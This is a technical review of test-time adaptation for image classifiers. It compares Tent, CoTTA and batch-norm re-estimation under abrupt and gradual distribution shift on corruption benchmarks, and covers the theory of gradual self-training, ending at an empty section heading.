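# Test-time adaptation under gradual and abrupt distribution shift: how Tent, CoTTA and later methods compare

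## Test-time adaptation and the ways a test distribution can change

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques that keep adjusting a trained model after deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most of the research concerns image recognition. A classifier trained on labelled photographs loses accuracy when the photographs it is given after deployment are foggier, noisier or darker than those in its training set. Test-time adaptation uses these new images to recover some of that accuracy. The field took shape around 2020 and grew quickly, and by 2024 the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) covered more than 400 papers.

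Much of the literature focuses on two methods. Tent, from 2020, tunes a small set of parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. CoTTA, from 2022, trains the model on predictions from a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's own, and keeps resetting a few of the model's weights to their original values. Whether either method helps depends a good deal on how the inputs change, which can be abruptly, gradually, or repeatedly over millions of images.

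### The problem and the online loop

The source model is the model as trained on labelled data, before any adaptation. Nearly all the work assumes that it then meets one particular kind of change, covariate shift. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label, with *s* marking the source data and *t* the test data. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

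$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a lorry photographed in fog should still be classified as a lorry. Test distributions can also change in other ways, such as in the mix of classes (label shift), but the large majority of methods address covariate shift, according to Xiao and Snoek.

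The data arrive as a test stream, a sequence of unlabelled batches. For each batch the model predicts, updates itself and moves on. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, write the update as an ordinary gradient step,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(x_t; \theta_t),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, which start at the source model's values, α for the learning rate and *x<sub>t</sub>* for the current batch. The unusual part is the loss *L*. It cannot contain a label, so methods build it out of the model's own outputs.

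Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that the gradient update comes after the prediction, so it only affects the next batch. When the input changes suddenly, the model therefore labels the first batch from the new distribution with weights tuned on the old one.

Test-time adaptation uses neither labels nor the training data. Labels are missing because the model must make predictions before anyone could collect and annotate the new images. Wang and colleagues list bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons why a model may be distributed without its training data, and add that reprocessing the data during testing may take too much computation. Medical images are the usual example of data withheld for privacy.

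These constraints separate test-time adaptation from related settings. Domain adaptation trains on source and target data together. Domain generalisation trains a model to be robust in advance and does not update it at test time. Source-free domain adaptation adapts without the source data, but makes several passes over the whole test set before predicting anything. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) describes an online setting in which the model sees each batch once and carries over what it learned from earlier batches to later ones. This can improve or worsen its later predictions.

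### Batch-norm re-estimation, the baseline to beat

One adjustment needs no loss and no gradient. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel of a layer, batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here *z* is the activation, the value the layer computes for an input, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. At deployment, the layer usually uses fixed values gathered over the training set.

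The frozen mean and variance fit the activations poorly when the images change. Fog, for instance, flattens contrast, so the activations in some channels cluster around a different value and subtracting the stored mean no longer centres them. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) plotted the activations of a small residual network on corrupted images and found that they drift outside the range of the training activations. The later layers then receive inputs of a kind they did not receive in training. Batch-norm re-estimation, which Nado and colleagues describe as a one-line code change, replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the current test batch. This brings the activations largely back into range.

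The gain is large for something so cheap. Schneider and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, on corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption at the same strength. No live stream offers 50,000 images at once, so the small-batch results matter more in practice. For those, the same group blended the two sets of statistics,

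$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and likewise for the variance, where *n* is the number of test images and *N* says how many images' worth of trust the stored values get. With eight images at a time, accuracy was 48.6%. Without blending (*N* = 0), it took about eight images to overtake the source model, and the benefit levelled off somewhere between 16 and 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached nearly the same place separately: 48.7% accuracy, from the same 39.2%, for a ResNet-50 on the same benchmark, with statistics from a few images (they give 32 as an example).

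Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics requires batch-normalisation layers, which many newer architectures lack. Very large training sets also seem to partly remove the problem it fixes. For the largest network that Schneider and colleagues tried, pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimation made results slightly worse. Nado and colleagues likewise report mixed results with pre-training, and weaker results on more natural shifts than on artificial corruption.

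Re-estimation is the right baseline for comparing sudden with gradual change because its output on a batch depends only on the source weights and that batch. It therefore neither benefits from a gradual shift to a hard domain nor degrades over a long stream. If another method scores differently on the same foggy batch depending on whether the fog appeared suddenly or gradually, the difference must come from what that method retained from earlier batches.

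### Abrupt, gradual, and four quantities that get confused

A domain is a stretch of test data with one distribution, such as images with one type of corruption at one strength. An abrupt sequence switches from one domain to the next between two batches. A gradual sequence changes its distribution in many small steps. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CoTTA, gives driving examples of both. The weather changes gradually from sunny to cloudy to rainy, while the light changes abruptly when a car leaves a tunnel, overexposing its camera.

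The two words hide several separate measurements. Researchers on data streams noticed this well before test-time adaptation existed, and Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, gave formal definitions to replace the loose ones. Their starting point is a distance *D*(*t*, *u*) between the distributions at times *t* and *u*. Adapted to test streams, four quantities need keeping apart:

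- The size of a change is the distance between the distributions before and after it.
- Its speed is how far the distribution moves per batch while the change is going on.
- The time spent in each domain is the number of images or batches that arrive before the next change begins.
- The total length of the stream counts everything, however many changes it contains.

Two hypothetical camera streams each contain 200 batches, with fog density ranging from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). In the first stream, 100 clear batches are followed by 100 dense ones. In the second, the first 75 batches are clear, the density rises by 0.02 per batch over the next 50, and the last 75 are dense. The streams have the same length, the same overall change in density and almost the same average density, but the largest change between neighbouring batches is 1 in the first stream and 0.02 in the second.

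In this example, the batches of half-thick fog replace some of the clear-air and dense-fog batches, so the streams differ in more than speed. An experimenter could keep 100 batches each of clear air and dense fog, but then the gradual stream would be longer. Speed therefore never varies entirely alone, and a careful experimenter reports which other quantities changed.

Whether a shift is gradual or abrupt also depends on how often the system processes a batch. Fog that takes ten minutes to form is gradual for a system that processes a thousand batches in that time, but abrupt for one that processes one batch before the fog and the next after it. Webb and colleagues leave the cut-off between abrupt and extended drift as a free constant that depends on the application, which seems right.

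"Gradual" is ambiguous in another way. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines gradual drift as a period in which two fixed distributions overlap and samples become increasingly likely to come from the new one. It uses "incremental drift" for a stream that passes through intermediate conditions. For the fog camera, gradual drift in this sense would mix clear and densely fogged images in changing proportions, without any images of thin mist. Maharana and colleagues note that test-time adaptation has benchmarks of both kinds. They pose different problems because a model can adapt to mist before it meets dense fog in an incremental stream, whereas in a mixed stream the first densely fogged image is already as hard as any later one, though such images are rare at first.

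### The corruption datasets

Most experiments take their domains from three datasets of artificially damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, and supplied CIFAR-10-C along with it. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
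|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 combinations. Many imitate physical effects. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, and a procedural algorithm draws the fog, with a new cloud for every image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to small images in 10 and 100 classes, with 10,000 test images per combination. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images per combination.

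The usual test stream presents the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5. On CIFAR that gives 150,000 images. On ImageNet-C the length varies between papers. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) counts 750,000 images at one severity, while Maharana and colleagues describe the common setting as 5,000 images per domain, or 75,000 in all. Two results on "ImageNet-C, severity 5" can therefore come from streams that differ tenfold in length.

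Corruptions at the same severity level can also shift the data by different amounts. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues report that an unadapted WideResNet-28 tested on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 has an error rate of 9.3% under the brightness corruption and 72.9% under impulse noise. Error rate is only a rough measure of the size of a shift, but Schneider and colleagues found that it correlates with a more direct measure, the distance between the batch-norm statistics of the corrupted images and the stored ones. The correlation was clearest within a single group of corruptions.

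Experimenters can also build gradual sequences by varying severity. Wang and colleagues raise each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lower it back to 1 before switching to the next type. This slows the change, but it also makes the stream easier, since most of it is now below severity 5. Without adaptation, the source model's average error on CIFAR-10-C is 43.5% in the abrupt sequence and 24.8% in the gradual one. Comparing a method's error across the two streams would therefore mix up the speed of the change with its severity. It is fairer to compare the method with the source model and with batch-norm re-estimation in the same stream.

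The total length of the test stream can vary independently of its other properties. Repeating the 15 CIFAR corruptions ten times yields 1.5 million images while keeping the size and speed of each change and the 10,000 images per domain the same.

### Two protocols

The early papers restored the source model before each new corruption. This per-domain reset protocol amounts to averaging 15 short experiments. Because every domain starts from the same source weights, the order of the corruptions and the speed of the change don't affect the result. The protocol therefore measures how well a method adapts to one fixed condition, not how well it handles drift.

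Under the continual protocol, the evaluator neither resets the model nor signals when the domain changes. A method may still restore weights by its own rule, as CoTTA does. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *RDumb* that resetting for every corruption has little relevance to deployment, where a system has to keep working for a long time. That is hard to dispute for a car or a security camera, but a factory that changes its lighting twice a year and logs the date can reset the model at each change.

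The choice of protocol can decide which method looks better. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with the WideResNet-28 source model and 10,000 images per corruption, Wang and colleagues measured these average error rates:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 43.5% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 20.4% |
| Tent, reset at each new corruption | 18.6% |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% |

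On the same images in the same order, Tent beats the baseline by 1.8 percentage points with resets but is marginally worse than no learning without them.

### Three ways to describe failure

Much of this trouble comes from error accumulation. Without labels, a model learns from pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions used as training targets. Wrong pseudo-labels make the model worse, and the worse model produces more of them. Suppose the model classifies a lorry in fog as a ship with 60% confidence. An update that rewards confidence raises that figure, and because the same parameters are used for all images, the model becomes slightly more likely to misclassify the next foggy lorry as a ship too. Wang and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be strongest when the distribution keeps changing, because the shift makes pseudo-labels noisier and confidence a less reliable sign of correctness.

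Forgetting occurs when adaptation erases what the source model had learned. In ordinary continual learning the word refers to earlier tasks, but in test-time adaptation, as Maharana and colleagues stress, the model risks losing the general competence it had before deployment. The symptom is that accuracy falls on hard images and does not recover when easy ones return. An average over the whole stream cannot distinguish forgetting from error accumulation, because both appear as errors that rise with time. Retesting the adapted model on clean images gives better evidence.

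Following Press and colleagues, a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted source model, whatever the cause. This definition is easy to check, but it sets a low bar wherever re-estimating batch statistics works well. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's error is 43.5%, so Tent without resets, at 20.7%, is far from collapse. A method could reach 40% error there without collapsing, but a user would still do far better by re-estimating batch statistics without any learning.

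## How Tent and CoTTA update a model

Tent and CoTTA both predict on a batch and then take a gradient step, but they use different losses, train different sets of weights and take the answer from different copies of the model. (Dequan Wang is the first author of the Tent paper and Qin Wang of the CoTTA paper. The two groups are separate.)

### Tent: sharper predictions

Tent's loss is the Shannon entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. If the model gives class *c* the probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, the entropy is

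$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Tent adjusts the model to lower the average entropy of its predictions over the batch. A prediction's entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely.

In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues justify this loss by observing that, on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy are wrong less often and stronger corruption raises entropy. Confidence therefore gives some information about correctness without labels, though the relationship is weak. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, adaptation usually lowered both entropy and the true loss, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

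Tent trains only the scale γ and shift β that each normalisation layer applies after normalising, so that the layer's output is γẑ + β. With α as the learning rate, the update is

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

The mean and variance inside ẑ come from the current batch, so Tent re-estimates the batch-norm statistics as well as learning the scales and shifts. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues updated only these because the model's weights are the only remaining record of the source data, and large changes could destroy that record. When they updated all the weights instead, the model never beat the unadapted source model. Updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm.

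Updating only the scales and shifts isn't always best. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects must recognise real ones, the source model's error was 56.1%. Tent reduced it to 45.6% by updating only the scales and shifts, and to 39.6% by updating everything except the final classifier.

### One prediction, right and wrong

A toy classifier shows what an entropy step does. It has two classes, lorry and ship, and a single normalised activation ẑ. Its score is *d* = γẑ + β, and its probability for lorry is *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). Differentiating the entropy gives

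$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d} = -d\,p(1-p)$$

A positive score *d* means lorry and a negative one means ship. The entropy formula doesn't include the true label, so a step that lowers the entropy always pushes *d* further from zero on the side where it already lies, even if that side is wrong.

Both images below show lorries, and for each one γ starts at 1 and β at 0. The learning rate is 1, a thousand times Tent's usual setting on CIFAR, so that one step has a visible effect.

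| Prediction | Probability of lorry, before → after | Entropy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% → 76% | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Confidently wrong | 10% → 3.4% | 0.33 → 0.15 |

The second update lowered entropy more than the first, so it is the better one by Tent's objective. But the wrong update also harms predictions on other images, because all images share γ and β. After it, γ is 1.43 and β is −0.20. The original model would have given a second lorry a 52% probability of being a lorry. The updated model gives it 48% and classifies it as a ship. In this toy example, the change in β moves the boundary between the classes, while the larger γ only makes the model more confident in its existing decisions.

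A moderately confident mistake moves the weights more than a nearly certain one. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the score approaches zero at 50% and 100% confidence. It peaks at about 82% confidence, and at 99% it is a fifth of its peak size.

Wang and colleagues recognised that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class already ranked highest. Tent guards against this by optimising over a batch, so that many images share one set of scales and shifts. This does not rule out trivial solutions entirely, because a model that predicts "ship" with full confidence for every image also has zero entropy. Unlike Tent, the 2020 source-free method SHOT includes a term that rewards variety among the predicted classes.

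Tent can increase a model's error when most of its predictions start out wrong. In one experiment in the Tent paper, a model trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on photographed house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

### Online and episodic Tent

Online Tent carries γ and β from each batch to the next. The learned values transfer between images with the same corruption. Wang and colleagues adapted on one set of CIFAR-100-C images and tested on another, and the error was within 0.1 percentage points of adapting on the test images themselves when the two sets were the same size. They also ran an offline version, which adapts on the whole test set and then predicts again. Its average error on ImageNet-C across all severities was 42.3%, compared with 44.0% for the online version.

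In episodic adaptation, as Seto (2024) defines it in *REALM*, the model updates on a batch and then returns to its starting weights. The update comes after the first prediction, so the batch has to pass through the model again for its predictions to benefit. Wang and colleagues tried this on street scenes, using a model trained on video game frames to label every pixel of a real photograph. After ten steps on a single image, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 36.4%, compared with 31.4% for batch-norm re-estimation. One street scene can serve as a batch because the model makes a prediction for each of its many pixels. An image classifier makes only one prediction per image, and the Tent paper says the method cannot adapt to one image at a time in that case.

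As with batch-norm re-estimation, episodic Tent's predictions on a batch don't depend on earlier batches. Whether the shift is gradual or abrupt therefore matters only for online Tent.

### CoTTA: learning from a slower copy

CoTTA keeps three copies of the model. The source copy never changes, the student learns by gradient steps, and the teacher is a running average of the student. All three start with the source weights. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

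1. The source copy predicts, and CoTTA records its confidence.
2. The teacher produces a pseudo-label, either directly or by averaging over altered copies of the image.
3. The student takes one gradient step towards the pseudo-label.
4. The teacher moves slightly towards the student.
5. CoTTA resets a random 1% of the student's weights to their source values.

The system's answer is the teacher's prediction, made before the update. Unlike Tent, CoTTA trains all of the student's weights.

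The student's loss in step 3 is the consistency loss

$$L = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the pseudo-label's probability for class *c* and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the student's. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues point out that using the student's own prediction as the target would turn this into Tent's entropy. The gradients behave differently, however. Because the teacher stays fixed during the student's step, the gradient in the two-class toy is

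$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = p - q$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability for lorry. The student moves towards the teacher from either side and stops when they agree, whereas Tent's push continues as long as any doubt remains. Take the misclassified lorry again, with the student 90% confident in ship and the teacher 75% confident. Both are wrong, yet a CoTTA step with the same learning rate raises the probability of lorry from 10% to 21%. If the teacher were 95% confident in ship, the step would strengthen the mistake.

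Everything therefore depends on the teacher having better predictions than the student. Step 4 sets its weights θ′ from the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = m\,\theta'_t + (1-m)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The factor *m* is close to 1. Wang and colleagues used an averaged teacher mainly to reduce error accumulation, because weights averaged over training steps often predict better than the latest weights. They also expected it to reduce forgetting, since the average includes weights from earlier versions of the model.

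Augmentation averaging also targets error accumulation, in cases where the shift is large. CoTTA uses the source copy's confidence as a stand-in for the size of the shift:

$$q = \begin{cases} f_{\theta'}(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{conf}(f_{\theta_0}(x)) \ge \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta'}(\mathrm{aug}_k(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the network, θ<sub>0</sub> the source weights, τ the confidence threshold and *K* the number of altered copies. On CIFAR, Wang and colleagues used 32 copies with random changes of colour and geometry, blur, mirroring and added noise. They included the threshold because altering images on which the model is already confident sometimes made results worse. Lee (2023), in *Towards Open Set Test Time*, observed that CoTTA's performance varies with the threshold's value. Predicting on the extra copies makes CoTTA much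 slower than most competing methods.

Random restoration addresses forgetting. For each layer's weights *W*, CoTTA draws a mask *M* of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 with probability *r*, and sets

$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M) \odot W$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and *W*<sub>0</sub> holds the source weights. At *r* = 0.01, a layer with a million weights has about 10,000 of them restored at every update. Wang and colleagues also credit restoration with making it safe to train every weight, which had failed for Tent.

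Tent and CoTTA use different main settings, and CoTTA's restoration probability also varies between papers. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran CoTTA from a widely used shared codebase whose default for that setting is a tenth of the original paper's value. The teacher factor and CoTTA's ImageNet learning rate in this table come from their runs.

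| Setting | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Normalisation scales and shifts | All |
| CIFAR optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 |
| ImageNet optimiser and learning rate | SGD with momentum, 0.00025 | SGD, 0.01 |
| Teacher factor *m* | None | 0.999 |
| Altered copies | None | 32 |
| Restoration probability *r* | None | 0.01 in the original paper, 0.001 in the codebase |

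### What each part of CoTTA contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time, using the same CIFAR-10-C stream and source model as in their comparison of Tent with and without resets.

| Version | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% |
| CoTTA with the averaged teacher only | 18.3% |
| With augmentation averaging added | 17.4% |
| With random restoration added | 16.2% |

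The first step down is the largest, but it changes two things at once, because Tent trains scales and shifts while every CoTTA version trains all the weights. It is also slightly puzzling, because the student and teacher are identical on the first batch. Without augmentation, *p* then equals *q* and the student has nothing to learn from the formula, so some small difference between the two copies must have started the learning.

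The error rates for individual corruptions fit the intended roles quite well. Augmentation averaging helped on the hard corruptions, where the source model's confidence should be low. The three kinds of noise and frosted glass account for almost nine-tenths of the total gain from augmentation averaging, which made results slightly worse on fog and contrast.

Over the first five corruptions, the average error was 22.3% with or without restoration. Over the last ten, restoration lowered the error from 14.9% to 13.1%. Without restoration, CoTTA did worse than plain batch-norm re-estimation on brightness and contrast, the eleventh and twelfth corruptions. This is roughly the pattern to expect if restoration protects against slow deterioration, though the ablation used only one order of corruptions.

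The value of augmentation depends on the dataset. Sójka and colleagues compared using 32 altered copies with using one, on streams that repeated the test sequence 20 times. Using 32 copies gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but made little difference on ImageNet-C. On DomainNet-126, which includes paintings and sketches, using a single copy gave 2 to 4% higher accuracy.

### The speed of the teacher

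Each teacher is an average of the previous teacher and the new student, so substituting the formula into itself expresses the teacher through its starting point and all the students since. After *n* updates, as Sójka and colleagues write it,

$$\theta'_n = m^n\,\theta_0 + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{n} m^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i$$

The weight on the starting point shrinks by the factor *m* at every update. Its half-life, the number of updates after which half of it remains, is

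$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln m}$$

With *m* = 0.999, the weight of an earlier state in the teacher's moving average halves after about 693 updates. A domain of 5,000 ImageNet-C images at batch size 64 provides about 78 updates, so the weight of the teacher's state at the start of the domain falls by only 7.5% (0.999<sup>78</sup> ≈ 0.925). After all 15 corruptions, or about 1,170 updates, the source model still has 31% of the weight.

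The weight on the teacher's starting point shrinks with each update, so it depends on the batch size as well as the number of images. With batches of 10, the same 5,000 images give 500 updates, and the weight falls by 39%. With 50,000 images per corruption and batches of 64, it falls by 54%. Two papers can therefore both report CoTTA results on ImageNet-C with a factor of 0.999, even though their teachers change by very different amounts within each domain.

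A 7.5% share can still matter if the student has moved a long way. Error rates on Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the CIFAR-10-C ablation, give a rough check. Batch-norm re-estimation had an error rate of 28.1%. Tent, whose updates act in full on the model that makes the next prediction, reached 24.8%, while CoTTA with only the averaged teacher reached 27.2%. A slow teacher would explain the difference, although the two methods also use different losses. Adding augmentation averaging lowered CoTTA's error rate to 24.5%, so CoTTA can do about as well as Tent even with a slow teacher.

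Sójka and colleagues varied the factor over 20 passes through the 15 corruptions at severity 5, with batch size 64. The source models were a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. These figures are accuracies, so higher is better:

| Factor *m* | Half-life in updates | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 14.9% | 23.6% |
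| 0.999 | 693 | 55.9% | 52.8% |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 | 68.6% | 55.1% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 78.3% | 50.9% |

A teacher that follows the student closely performs very badly on both datasets, because it soon copies the student's mistakes and returns them as labels. The best update speed differs between the two datasets, and on ImageNet-C a teacher that updates too slowly does slightly worse. Sójka and colleagues then tested a teacher that is never updated.

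### The speed of random restoration

The same arithmetic applies to restoration: a given weight goes *n* updates without being restored with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the original paper's *r* = 0.01, the half-life is 69 updates, so about 54% of the student's weights return to their source values at least once over a 78-update ImageNet-C domain. At the codebase's *r* = 0.001, the half-life is again 693 updates, and only 7.5% do.

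Restoration limits how far the student's weights can move from their source values. If every update changed a weight by the same amount in the same direction, its average distance from the source value would level off at about 1/*r* times the size of one update, or 100 times at *r* = 0.01 and 1,000 times at *r* = 0.001. Restoration also keeps adding source weights to the teacher average through the student, even though the term *m<sup>n</sup>*θ<sub>0</sub> in the unrolled average vanishes on a long stream. This qualifies the conclusion by Sójka and colleagues that the teacher loses its anchor to the source model.

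The anchor was weak in their runs over 20 passes. Switching restoration off reduced CoTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 52.7% and barely changed it on ImageNet-C (52.8% with restoration at 0.001, 53.5% without). The original paper's setting of 0.01 reached only 24.8% on ImageNet-C, below the 31.4% of batch-norm re-estimation. One likely reason is that restoration undoes useful and harmful learning alike. *Exploring Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection in Continually Changing Environments* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that restoring randomly chosen weights may also erase knowledge that matters for the current domain.

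### Sudden change and drift

After an abrupt shift, both Tent and CoTTA re-estimate their normalisation statistics on the first new batch, so this part of the correction is immediate. Tent's learned scales and shifts then respond at full strength from the second batch onwards. Tent should therefore improve quickly within the new domain if most of its predictions there are right. If many are wrong, it should deteriorate just as quickly and carry the damage into the next domain.

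CoTTA's teacher should change little during a short domain. At *m* = 0.999, it averages the student's weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about 13 ImageNet-C domains of 5,000 images (78 updates each). It can therefore learn what a dozen corruptions have in common, but not much about the current one. Because the average moves slowly, a student that adapts badly during one domain also has little effect on the teacher.

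The teacher should respond to fast drift much as it does to a jump. In the two 200-batch fog streams described earlier, one jumps from clear air to dense fog at the midpoint and the other thickens over 50 batches. If the student always has the ideal weights for the current fog, and those weights shift in proportion to the fog's density, the teacher's weights move 9.5% of the way to the dense-fog weights by the end of the abrupt stream and 9.6% by the end of the gradual one.

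The teacher follows the student more closely when the drift is slow. If the student moves steadily, the teacher eventually trails it by about 1,000 updates. After a drift of 10,000 updates, the teacher is behind by about a tenth of the total distance, whereas after a drift of 78 updates it has covered only 4% of the distance. Slow drift also helps the pseudo-labels, because the model is more likely to label each new batch correctly when the steps are small.

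Restoration always moves the student's weights towards the source model, never towards the previous domain, so whether it helps depends on where the drift leads. It helps the student return to weights suited to clear air when fog comes and goes, but if the fog thickens and stays, it keeps undoing weight changes that are still useful.

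## Theory of adapting to small steps and to large jumps

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) formalised the idea that small steps keep most pseudo-labels correct in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They analysed gradual self-training, which works through a series of domains in order. In each domain, the current classifier labels the images, and a new classifier trains on those labels until it fits them.

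### Two moving clusters and a threshold

Suppose a classifier measures a single feature of each image. Ships have values spread evenly from 0 to 2 and lorries from 4 to 6, so a threshold at 3 separates them with a margin of 1 unit on each side. After each shift in these values, the classifier labels the new images using the old threshold, then moves the threshold to the middle of the gap between the two labelled groups.

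If both clusters move up by 0.5 per step, the classifier keeps labelling every image correctly and the threshold moves with the clusters. After eight steps, the ships lie between 4 and 6, the lorries lie between 8 and 10, and the threshold is at 7. If the clusters make the same move in one jump, every image lies above the old threshold of 3. The classifier then labels them all as lorries, and self-training has no images labelled as ships to learn from.

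Whether the classifier can recover from an intermediate jump depends on the learning rule. After a jump of 2, half the ships fall on each side of the old threshold, which stays where it is because it already lies between the two labelled groups. A rule that puts the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages would move it to about 4.2, which separates the classes perfectly. Neither rule can recover from the jump of 4.

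Kumar and colleagues give an example with two features and three domains. In the source domain, both features equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first feature never changes, but the second shrinks to a third of its size in the middle domain and then changes sign in the last. A source classifier that relies only on the second feature is right on every image in the source domain and wrong on every image in the last. Self-training directly on the last domain fits a new classifier to these wrong labels.

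In the middle domain, however, the source classifier's labels are all correct, and the second feature has become too weak to provide the full margin alone. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the new classifier has to give the first feature a weight of at least 0.8, which is enough to classify the last domain correctly.

### The error bound and its growth

The theorem covers linear classifiers whose weights have length at most *R*, which corresponds to a margin of 1/*R*. It assumes that no image has to move further than ρ to turn one domain's distribution for a class into the next domain's, and that ρ is smaller than the margin. It also assumes that the mix of classes stays constant. The loss *L* is 0 for a correct prediction with the full margin, 1 for a wrong prediction, and in between for a correct prediction inside the margin. If a classifier θ from domain *P* labels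 *n* images from the next domain *Q*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the new classifier θ′ satisfies

$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta, P) + L^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *L*\* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on *Q*, and *B* is an upper bound on the typical size of the inputs. The last term shrinks as the number of images grows.

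The first term comes from counting the images that could get a wrong label. An image that was further than ρ from the boundary can't have crossed it, and the old loss limits how many images were closer. The factor of 2 arises because wrong labels count twice in the proof, once when the new classifier fits them and once when converting the result back to true labels.

The factor compounds over *T* steps. If neighbouring domains differ by half the margin, the factor is 4. With a source loss of 0.001, the bound is then 0.256 after three steps and exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, after four, even with unlimited unlabelled data. For tiny shifts the factor is still 2, and the bound exceeds 1 after nine steps. The theorem therefore explains why each step should be smaller than the margin, but not why many tiny steps should work better than a few moderate ones.

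Kumar and colleagues showed that the exponential growth is more than a weakness of the proof by constructing a one-feature example in which the loss roughly doubles every two steps until half the images are misclassified. If the classes are ships and lorries, a few lorries start on the wrong side of the threshold. Their wrong labels hold the threshold in place while more lorries cross it, and each group that crosses is about twice as large as the one before. A single threshold placed further over would have classified every domain perfectly.

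Under stronger assumptions, errors don't build up. Kumar and colleagues considered two classes that form round Gaussian clouds, whose centres move slowly compared with the distance between them. Given unlimited data and a nearly optimal source classifier, gradual self-training reaches the best possible classifier for the target. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution near the current one, which real training may not do.

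### Why regularisation and hard labels matter

If the weights have no limit, a classifier can reduce its loss without learning anything. Multiplying all the weights by a large number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes each one more confident, so the loss on the classifier's own labels falls to zero. With a limit, the classifier has to reduce the loss by moving its boundary away from the images.

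A hard label is a single class, while a soft label gives a probability for each class. If the targets are the model's own soft predictions, the model already fits them as well as possible, so training on them doesn't change it. The same is true of CoTTA's student whenever its predictions match its teacher's exactly.

### Rotating digits and yearbook portraits

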